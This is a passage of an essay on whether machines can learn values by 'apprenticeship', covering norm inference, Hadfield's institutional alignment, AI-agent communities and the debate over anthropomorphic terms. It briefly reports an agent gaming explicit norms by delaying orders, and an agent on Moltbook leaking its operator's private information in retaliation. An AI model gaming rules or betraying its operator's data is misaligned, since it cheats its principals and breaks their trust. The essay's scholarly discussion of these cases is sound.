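A norm still differs from its encoding in two ways. First, other rewards can outweigh a numerical penalty. If leaving edges bare loses 5 points but allows an extra sale worth 8, the best policy is to leave them bare, and under the reward function this is not a mistake. The designer can raise the penalty until bare edges never improve the total score, but has to know in advance that the tailors regard the finish as an obligation. Second, the encoding does not show which reward function is right. The master's record, like the delivery driver's, fits both a function that permits bare edges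 on busy days and one that forbids them but allows for occasional weakness.

### Inferring rules from a record

Arnold and colleagues propose storing norms explicitly, as statements of what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden in given conditions. The program then seeks reward only among the actions that satisfy the norms as far as possible. People can tell it a new norm in words, and it can cite the norm when somebody asks it to justify an action.

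A program can also infer such rules from behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, do this using *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events. In it, G means "always", F means "now or at some later time", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". For instance,

G(faulty → F repaired)

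says that whenever a seam is faulty, somebody repairs it sooner or later.

The program looks for a short formula that the expert obeys much better than random behaviour would. Kasenberg and Scheutz measure obedience by a *violation cost*, the smallest number of steps one would have to delete from the record for the formula to hold, with later steps counting for less. A rule can therefore still explain the expert's behaviour even if the expert occasionally breaks it.

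This allows for lapses, but the program may still not recognise one. Here are two rules for the twenty pairs of trousers, leaving out the discount for later steps and assuming that a random tailor finishes half the pairs:

| Rule | Symbols in the formula | Master's violations | Random tailor's violations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always finish the edges | 2 | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| Always finish the edges or be busy | 4 | 0 | 9 | −9 |

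The first rule is shorter, but the second fits better because it treats the master's two lapses as a permitted exception. Kasenberg and Scheutz let the designer choose between such formulas according to how much the designer values simplicity. But whether busy days are an exception depends on what tailors recognise, which a preference for short formulas cannot establish.

In the first of two small tests of the method, an agent kept trying to reach a good state, though each attempt had only a 1% chance of success. It succeeded once in 30 steps. A version of the program that used only what happened usually settled on a formula that nothing could satisfy. A version that used the agent's actions found the right rule, "always be in the good state", in all 20 runs. Looking at actions lets the program distinguish bad luck from disobedience, which is part of what people do when they judge intentions.

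The second problem involved a cleaning robot that had to stop vacuuming to recharge. The program never recovered its designers' rule, to keep vacuuming until the room was clean, but found a simpler one that led to the same behaviour, that the room should always be clean. The action-based version took about nine hours for a problem with only 77 situations. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that ordinary reward functions could express both goals and that inverse reinforcement learning would probably find them faster. The experiments show that a program can infer readable rules, but they do not include the kind of history-dependent norm that motivated the work.

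An agent can also exploit explicit rules. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis about agents that learn under advisers with explicit norms, describes *norm avoidance*, in which an agent games the norms much as other agents game their rewards. If the rule excuses bare edges on busy days, a program might delay orders to make every day busy. A tailor who did that would be following the rule as written, but colleagues would still call it cheating.

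### Hadfield's case for aligning with institutions

Gillian Hadfield, an economist who has taught law for decades, argues in *Alignment is social* (2025) that human groups depend on shared judgements about which behaviour is acceptable, which they reach through *institutions*. Hadfield uses the word broadly, to include conversations about who left the milk out in the office kitchen as well as courts and parliaments. AI developers usually collect people's preferences, or write principles into a document, and train a model on the result. Hadfield argues that this misdescribes how human groups work, and that researchers are looking for norms in the wrong place.

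On this view, a written constitution alone is of limited use to a machine. Its drafters have to use general phrases such as "due process" so that it will last, and judges then decide what the phrases mean in particular cases, following rules about evidence, argument and earlier decisions. The decisions also change over time. When an audience member suggested that training on human feedback could extract each person's own picture of the institutions, Hadfield agreed that people have such pictures but said they go out of date. For example, attitudes to masks changed quickly during the Covid pandemic, and a model trained on the previous month's attitudes would have been wrong.

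Hadfield wants machines to have *normative competence*, the general ability to enter a community and work out what it accepts. People can do this almost anywhere, without knowing the rules beforehand. Hadfield argues that research on norms has focused too much on whether people comply and too little on what they punish.

A newcomer could therefore decide between the two rules for the trousers by watching how another tailor reacts to the bare edges. If the tailor shrugs, there may be an exception for busy days, but if the tailor makes a sharp remark and the master looks embarrassed, there probably isn't. The sewing is the same in both cases, so a program that records only the expert's actions would miss the most useful evidence.

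At the time of the talk, Hadfield's group was testing this idea with language-model agents that join an established community. Some of the agents are told to watch what the others punish. The group wanted to know whether these agents are better at identifying which authority the community follows and at detecting what Hadfield calls *silly rules*, whose content is arbitrary. A newcomer can guess that a community will have some rule about sharing food, but can't work out a silly rule by considering what would be useful. The rules of daxing were also arbitrary, and three-year-olds learned them within minutes.

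Hadfield also uses an example from earlier research on AI safety. A robot learns to carry boxes across a room for a reward, and then a vase is placed in its path. The reward does not account for vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker paid a dollar a box would walk around the vase, foreseeing that the employer might deduct the cost or fire them and that other people would think them an idiot. Hadfield concludes that the worker's contract contains unwritten terms, which the worker fills in by predicting how others would judge the act. *Digital institutions*, such as a service that tells an agent in real time whether an action is acceptable, might help machines fill in such terms too.

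*Alignment is social*, the abstract of Hadfield's 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, also proposes training models to give justifications that stand up in debate, and having juries of ordinary people oversee how models behave.

The worker's reasons for avoiding the vase all concern consequences for the worker, which shows how Hadfield's competence differs from MacIntyre's entry into a practice. Bare edges are inside the trousers, where other tailors may never look. A competent newcomer could correctly predict that tailors would disapprove of the edges if they saw them, but that they won't see them. Predicting the judgement alone gives the newcomer no reason to respect it when no one is looking. MacIntyre's chess player has such a reason, because a player who wins by cheating misses what chess has to offer.

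Competence also does not determine what a machine should do when a community's rules are unjust. Hadfield presents the theory as behavioural science and leaves such choices for people to make through their institutions. For example, the talk does not settle whether agents should boycott a company that discriminates in hiring.

Another audience member said that institutions stay close to human interests partly because humans have to run them, and worried that agents could weaken this connection. Hadfield answered that machines can be aligned with institutions without being allowed to take part in them, and that alignment should come first. But Hadfield expects that agents that run businesses will need to hold property and make contracts, and may eventually want a say in how the law develops.

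### What would count as machine membership?

A member of a trade does some of its work, answers to the other members for lapses, and can point out other people's lapses. Some recent systems do a few of these things.

In *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022) put an agent on a photo-sharing network, where it asked strangers questions about their pictures. It learned both from the answers and from which questions people were willing to answer. Over eight months it interacted with 236,000 people and became 112% better at recognising new visual information. In a controlled comparison, it did 25.6% better than a method that did not account for whether people would want to answer its questions.

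This agent learned something about the norms of conversation by taking part, as Lave and Wenger's newcomers do. However, its reward made courtesy a means of getting information. People could refuse to help by ignoring a question they disliked, but that is much weaker than holding the agent to a standard. The three-year-olds who enforced a game's rules only on their own group would probably have treated the agent as an outsider.

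Agents have also had their own communities. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and had more than 2.8 million registered agents within three weeks. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, analysed 231,080 posts and 1.55 million comments. Only 7% of the comments replied to another comment, compared with 30–50% on Reddit, a discussion site for people. The other 93% responded to the original post. Statements outnumbered questions by about nine to one. The average number of comments per post fell from 31.7 in the first phase to 1.7 in the third, even though the platform had removed most of the spam.

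The 93% figure may be somewhat too high for popular posts, because the data included at most the first 100 comments on each. But the pattern was the same in the last phase, when few posts had 100 comments. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents may lack the sense of belonging that keeps human communities going after the novelty fades. Most of these agents had other jobs, as assistants or programmers, and nothing on Moltbook depended on their staying.

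The agents showed some signs of shared standards. They coined the term "LinkedIn Molty" to mock generic, inauthentic posts. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious case, in which an agent leaked its operator's private information in apparent retaliation. Other agents called this "digital arson", proposed technical safeguards and sanctioned the offender without any central authority. One agent, which had registered on more than 130 platforms, judged each platform by whether anyone there had ever changed their mind.

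The agents' condemnation of the leak is weak evidence of a community holding a member to account. A single researcher coded the observations, the research team ran agents on the platforms, and people may have written some of the posts. The models had also learned from human text that includes many online quarrels, so an agent that writes an indignant reply to a leak may be repeating a pattern from that text. One test would be whether the agents that condemned the leak guarded their own operators' secrets more carefully afterwards, including when no other agent could see.

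It is also unclear what the offender lost. A tailor shunned by the rest of Tailors' Alley could have lost a living, while an agent with a bad reputation could presumably register again under a new name. Hadfield discusses *legal personhood* for agents partly as an answer to this kind of problem. A customer could then sue the agent itself and a court could seize its assets, as courts already do with companies. Legal personhood would imply nothing about whether the agent has feelings. The alternative is to register every agent so that others can trace it to a person or company responsible for what it does. The agent would then be more like a new apprentice, whose master answers to the customer for bad seams.

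## Does the word "apprenticeship" mislead arguments about teaching values to machines?

AI researchers have argued for half a century about whether to name programs after human abilities. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), McDermott criticised colleagues who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He argued, in a passage quoted in *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what needed proving, and may mislead many people, including the researcher. He recommended calling the loop G0034 and then trying to persuade somebody that it carried out part of understanding.

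*Truly Part of You* describes another of McDermott's examples. Some programs represented happiness as a state of mind by linking the label HAPPINESS to the label STATE-OF-MIND. If a programmer renames the second label G1073, the program contains only the statement that happiness is a G1073. The program runs as before, but the programmer can no longer fill in the missing meaning from personal experience of happiness.

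Agre (1997), who earned a doctorate in AI at MIT and later became a social scientist, thought the problem went deeper than careless labels, because AI researchers need both the everyday meaning of a term and a formal one. Without a formal definition of "planning", nobody could write a program that plans. But if researchers had used an invented word for the same procedure, the result would have seemed much less of an achievement, since for Agre part of the achievement is being able to describe a running program as planning a shopping trip.

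Agre also found that the double meaning made ideas hard to dispute. A plan in a program was a specific kind of data structure, but the word also covered any orderly human behaviour. AI researchers therefore thought that anyone who denied that people get through the morning by executing such data structures was denying that human behaviour had any order. Agre, who had had the same trouble as a student, did not accuse them of deception. One remedy was to fill notebooks with detailed accounts of everyday activities such as washing the dishes, and to notice how poorly the theory of planning fitted them.

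The word "apprenticeship" can confuse arguments about teaching values to machines. Someone who doubts that a machine could learn values by matching feature expectations may seem to doubt that anybody learns values by working beside good people.

Some critics also object to the word "learning". *Why Machine Learning Is a Misnomer* (2024) compares algorithms with theories of human learning and agency and concludes that the word does not fit what algorithms do. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the proposal that gave the field its name. Its drafters conjectured that people could describe every aspect of learning precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and Bender objects that they then treated this as established. Bender adds that if machines learn from data, and can learn as generally as people do, data must be able to represent everything about human experience.

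How convincing this is depends partly on whether one prefers Sfard's metaphor of learning as acquisition or as participation, since Abbeel and Ng's program acquired a skill but did not join anyone in using it.

Inie and colleagues, in a paper summarised by Glessmer (2026), treat names of human roles as overclaims that describe what developers might wish they could build. "Apprentice" would presumably be one. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) describes how such names can protect a claim from criticism through *glosslighting*, in which a speaker uses a familiar word, benefits from its everyday associations, and retreats to a narrow technical definition when somebody objects. By the paper's definition, the speaker need not intend to deceive. One of its examples is "alignment", which suggests moral harmony between machines and people but in practice often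 means something like training on people's recorded preferences. Similarly, if a company said that its robot had learned good conduct "through apprenticeship", few customers would think of feature expectations.

### The specialists' reply

Researchers can reply that nobody in the field relies on the everyday meaning of "apprenticeship". A physicist who says that gravity does work on a falling stone does not mislead other physicists. Abbeel and Ng defined apprenticeship learning when they introduced it, and their abstract said that the algorithm might never recover the expert's reward function. Their theorems would still hold if the algorithm were called G0034, because the proofs don't rely on any facts about apprentices.

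Agre reports a more combative version of this reply, in which researchers told critics who disliked a formal definition to write a better one and build a working system with it. The researchers saw insisting on the ordinary meaning as a preference for vagueness. Even Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* grants that some of the disputed terms, including "agent" and "machine learning", have legitimate technical origins. McDermott's 1976 paper was harsh, but he ended it by calling most AI researchers responsible people who knew the pitfalls.

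This reply is convincing for theorems and experiments but weaker for the reasons people give for caring about them. Abbeel and Ng's comparison with teaching someone to drive relies on the everyday meaning of "apprenticeship". Specialists also don't always keep to one definition, and Islam's dissertation is an example.

### Experiments on readers

Experiments should be able to detect whether human-sounding words mislead people. The largest effect one might fear has not appeared in the two studies that varied the style of a description. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 people in the United States seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. One version of the text on language models said that nobody fully understands how they "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that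 nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, people answered questions such as who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether humans might lose control of it.

The combined results for the two technologies favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the thirteenth. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe and came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data on AI's perceived effect on society were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they had not. People could evidently change their minds in one sitting, but content influenced them more than style did. Hou and colleagues leave open whether years of exposure to such language would have an effect.

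Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people to choose between pairs of fictitious products, with one product in each pair described in human terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described that way. However, in the first of two studies, about 57% of the choices people made for themselves went to products described as thinking or knowing, though the results varied with the kind of product.

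*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) reports two studies, with 397 and 622 people, in which the term used for a decision-making system affected how complex laypeople thought it was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

The studies may not conflict, since Langer and Grgić-Hlača changed the name of the system, while Hou and colleagues changed the phrases around it and kept the term "deep learning models" even in their less human version. "Apprenticeship learning" is a name, so the 2021 result is probably more relevant. However, none of the three studies tested the word "apprenticeship", and all of them measured the impressions of ordinary readers. People who write about machine values have usually read the definition, but they may still depend on the everyday meaning, which one can check by examining their arguments.

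### Replacing the word

McDermott's renaming works on arguments as well as programs. One can replace "apprenticeship learning" in an argument with "fitting a policy to recorded behaviour" and check whether each step is still supported.

Replacing "apprenticeship" with a dull description does not by itself refute an argument. "Changing the connections between nerve cells" is presumably a fair description of what happens inside a tailor's apprentice, who still learns to sew. The replacement can only show that a step in the argument has lost its support, and somebody may find other support for it. The replacement phrase must also be accurate. It suits Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and behavioural cloning, but for DAgger or LEAP it would have to add that an expert responds to what the program does.

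### Virtue from exemplars

In *The Virtuous Machine* (2018), Berberich and Diepold argue that machines could become moral in much the way Aristotle thought people do. Aristotle held that practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for, comes from experience. The two point out that machine learning also works from experience. People can gain practical wisdom by observing *moral exemplars*, people of outstanding character, and Berberich and Diepold propose that machines do this through apprenticeship learning. They mean the narrow technique, which relies on inverse reinforcement learning.

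The program would need recordings of exemplars. Berberich and Diepold consider Plutarch's biographies, the Bible and reports about Muhammad, but expect these to be too few and too remote from modern situations. They suggest recording how large numbers of people act in a set of test situations. These people would not always act well, though they would probably behave better than usual because they would know they were being recorded. Each culture could choose its exemplars democratically.

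In their summary, Berberich and Diepold argue that people have aligned their values by learning from virtuous exemplars for centuries, so it seems reasonable to build machines with the same capability. If "the same capability" is replaced with a description of what the machine does, the argument becomes that people have long acquired values from exemplars, so fitting a policy to recorded behaviour is a reasonable way to give values to a machine. The human history supports that conclusion only if the two processes share whatever made the human one succeed. Berberich and Diepold assume that they do when they call it the same capability.

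One reason for doubt comes from their own paper, which lists three influences on a person's moral development: other people's reactions, reflection on one's own past actions, and observation of exemplars. The people who learned from exemplars over the centuries had all three, so their success is little evidence of what observation alone would achieve. Similarly, the success of teenagers who practise driving with a parent is little evidence of what they could learn from the passenger seat.

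Berberich and Diepold set aside whether a machine can be truly moral. They count it as moral for practical purposes if people who deal with it cannot tell its moral behaviour from a human's. A fitted policy might still meet this weaker standard in situations like the recorded ones. Showing that it did would require testing the machine, but no premise about Plutarch's readers.

Berberich and Diepold argue that a temperate machine would have no desire for limitless self-improvement and would not want to get rid of its temperance, because that would be part of its character. This does not follow if the machine's temperance is a policy fitted to recordings of moderate people. The recordings might show how these people eat, spend and argue, but none of them could rewrite their own minds, so the recordings do not show whether they would have.

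Berberich and Diepold concede that such a machine would have difficulty giving reasons for its actions, especially if it used a neural network, and that it could not take responsibility without giving reasons. This is a serious gap in a theory of machine virtue, because they quote with approval a description of the virtuous person as someone who perceives the right reason for acting and has a desire in harmony with it.

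### Whose coffee?

A simpler proposal is that a robot should watch people, infer their reward function and act on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that the robot would then adopt people's desires as its own, which is a separate problem from the one about teaching that led to their cooperative game. For example, a robot could use inverse reinforcement learning to infer from people's behaviour, especially in the morning, that they want coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee. They consider this flaw easy to fix. The designer gives the robot the permanent objective of maximising the human's reward, so that everything it learns about coffee helps it to serve the human.

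Replacing "apprenticeship" with "policy fitting" makes the flaw obvious, since a policy fitted to a person's morning routine would have the robot make a drink for itself rather than for the person. Abbeel and Ng did not face this problem because their program took over the driver's job, and the aim of avoiding collisions suits both the program and the driver.

Recordings cannot show which kind of case one is dealing with. Suppose that Anna lives alone and a robot watches her make coffee every day. The designer's list might include any of these features:

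- Whoever makes the coffee gets a cup.
- Anna gets a cup.
- Anyone in the kitchen who would like coffee gets a cup.

All three have the same total in every recording, so a program that matches totals cannot distinguish them. A robot that rewards the first makes coffee for itself, one that rewards the second serves Anna but ignores her guests, and one that rewards the third serves everybody. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' solution amounts to choosing Anna's reward in advance. This is sensible for a household robot, but the robot has not learned that choice from Anna.

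A human apprentice is meant to adopt the standards of the trade and keep to them even when the master does not. This differs from copying the master's preferences or merely serving them. An apprentice may have to fetch the master's coffee but need not share the taste for it. On the busiest day of the year, a robot that maximised a master tailor's reward might help to leave trouser edges unfinished, whereas an apprentice who had adopted the trade's standards would have grounds to object.

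The robot in this proposal therefore has more in common with a personal assistant than with an apprentice. Employers have to design incentives for employees who have desires of their own, which economists call a *principal–agent problem*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot has no such desires and goes wrong only because it does not know what the human wants. English masters could not assume this about their apprentices, so indentures forbade gambling and visits to taverns. The robot in the cooperative game has no desires of its own by definition, because its payoff is the human's reward, but training may not produce a machine that fits this definition.

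The corrected proposal is to use recorded behaviour to estimate what a person wants, and then provide it. This no longer depends on a comparison with apprentices. It is still hard to tell people's goals from their mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out, and different people want incompatible things, a problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave to later research.

### Raising a model

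Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, compare training a language model with bringing up a child. Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called *pre-training*, and adjust its behaviour afterwards. Aydin and colleagues consider the values added in the later stage superficial and easy for users to get round. They want developers to build in values from the first token of training, so that the model's knowledge and values are hard to separate.

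Their method is to rewrite the text. Before *Moby Dick* begins, a narrator would say that they are reading the novel today. A kind grandfather might teach lessons about forestry and also talk about stewardship. Simple definitions of honesty would come early in training, followed by historical examples of corruption and then ethical dilemmas in medicine and law. Existing language models would do most of the rewriting because there is so much text.

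Aydin and colleagues say that people develop empathy and trust by taking part in social life, not by watching it. Yet in place of social life, they propose scripted dialogues that the model learns to predict. In their sample, the grandfather says that people will be kind to those who are kind to them, and the narrator agrees. The narrator agrees whatever reply the model would have generated, and the grandfather cannot respond to any objection in that reply. The proposal therefore amounts to fitting a model to the recorded upbringing of a fictional child, which by Aydin and colleagues' own distinction is watching rather than taking part.

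They also observe that a model begins to act only in the later stage, when developers fine-tune it or train it on human feedback and people respond to what the model itself has written. If a child's upbringing is the guide, this is an argument for improving the later stage, which they compare to putting lipstick on a pig. Developers do have a reasonable excuse for not making the earliest training interactive, since a model has to learn basic language first.

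Much of the proposal does not depend on the comparison with a child. Text with a consistent narrator might give a model a steadier character, and values that appear throughout its training might be harder to remove than values added at the end. Researchers could test this by training one small model on ordinary text and another on a rewritten version, then trying to subvert both. Aydin and colleagues report no experiments and describe their ideas as food for thought. In a footnote they warn against relying too much on comparisons with people, but add that humans are the only example we have of aligning an organism with general intelligence. This is a good reason to look for hypotheses in child-rearing, but it does not make them more likely to work on a text predictor.

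### The opposite mistake

Although these arguments fail, a machine may not need a place in a community to find out what people value, or to behave accordingly. It does need one if "learning values" means coming under an obligation to other members, but only because of that definition. The conclusion that a machine outside a community can learn nothing about values therefore also depends on an ambiguous phrase.

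Lave learned a great deal about the standards of Tailors' Alley without becoming a tailor. She could talk to the tailors, and they could correct her mistakes. Historians of apprenticeship have no such contact with a London master of the 1690s, but they can tell from contracts what such masters expected of an apprentice.

A critic could answer that historians grew up among people and bring that experience to the archive. This is a better argument than the blanket claim, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone does not reveal values and that a learner needs some assumptions to start from. But designers can supply some of those assumptions without the machine joining a group, and with such help Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' program learned the values of simulated firefighters. Aydin and colleagues also assume that a model absorbs values from raw text during pre-training,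 though they object that nobody has chosen which ones.

Critics of the word "learning" could make the same mistake by arguing that machines cannot pick up values because they do not really learn. Renaming a process does not change what it can do. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, agrees that shared words can lead people to credit machines with abilities they lack, but rejects the claim that machines do things in a fundamentally different way from humans. One can test whether a fitted policy treats people well without settling that dispute.

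### Competence, correction and accountability

One way to sort these arguments is by what has to happen when the machine makes a mistake. Some conclusions hold as long as mistakes are rare. Others require that somebody notices the mistake and the machine changes as a result. In a third group, the people affected are entitled to an explanation or a remedy.

| Conclusion | What it requires | Are recordings enough? |
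|---|---|---|
| A program can drive about as well as the person recorded | Copied competence | Yes, on similar roads, if the features cover what matters |
| A machine can act as exemplars do in familiar situations | Copied competence | Possibly, with enough good recordings |
| A robot can serve somebody well in situations it has never seen them face | Correction | Not reliably, because the recordings may fit several accounts of what the person wants |
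| A model can develop empathy by taking part in social life | Correction, at least | No, because nobody in a script responds to the model |
| A machine can take responsibility for the harm it does | Accountability to others | No, because others must be able to demand reasons and a remedy |

Arguments that depend on correcting the learner can apply to machines, since DAgger and human feedback both provide some correction. But people also use "apprenticeship learning" for methods that provide none, so a reader can't tell from the name whether a method includes correction.

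Neither more recordings nor more corrections would provide the accountability that Arnold and colleagues asked for. Berberich and Diepold accept that somebody has to take responsibility for harm and that victims have a right to an explanation. Brookings warns that human-sounding terms can blur this responsibility. A company could, for example, blame an accident on its "apprentice". But Hou and colleagues found that, after a single reading, human-sounding descriptions made little or no difference to how people ranked the responsibility of the user, the developer and the AI system.

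One party can answer for another's mistake. If a hospital uses a program to sort X-rays and accepts liability for its errors, the hospital still has to explain a missed fracture to the patient, but it can justify using the program by the program's competence and by how well the staff correct it.
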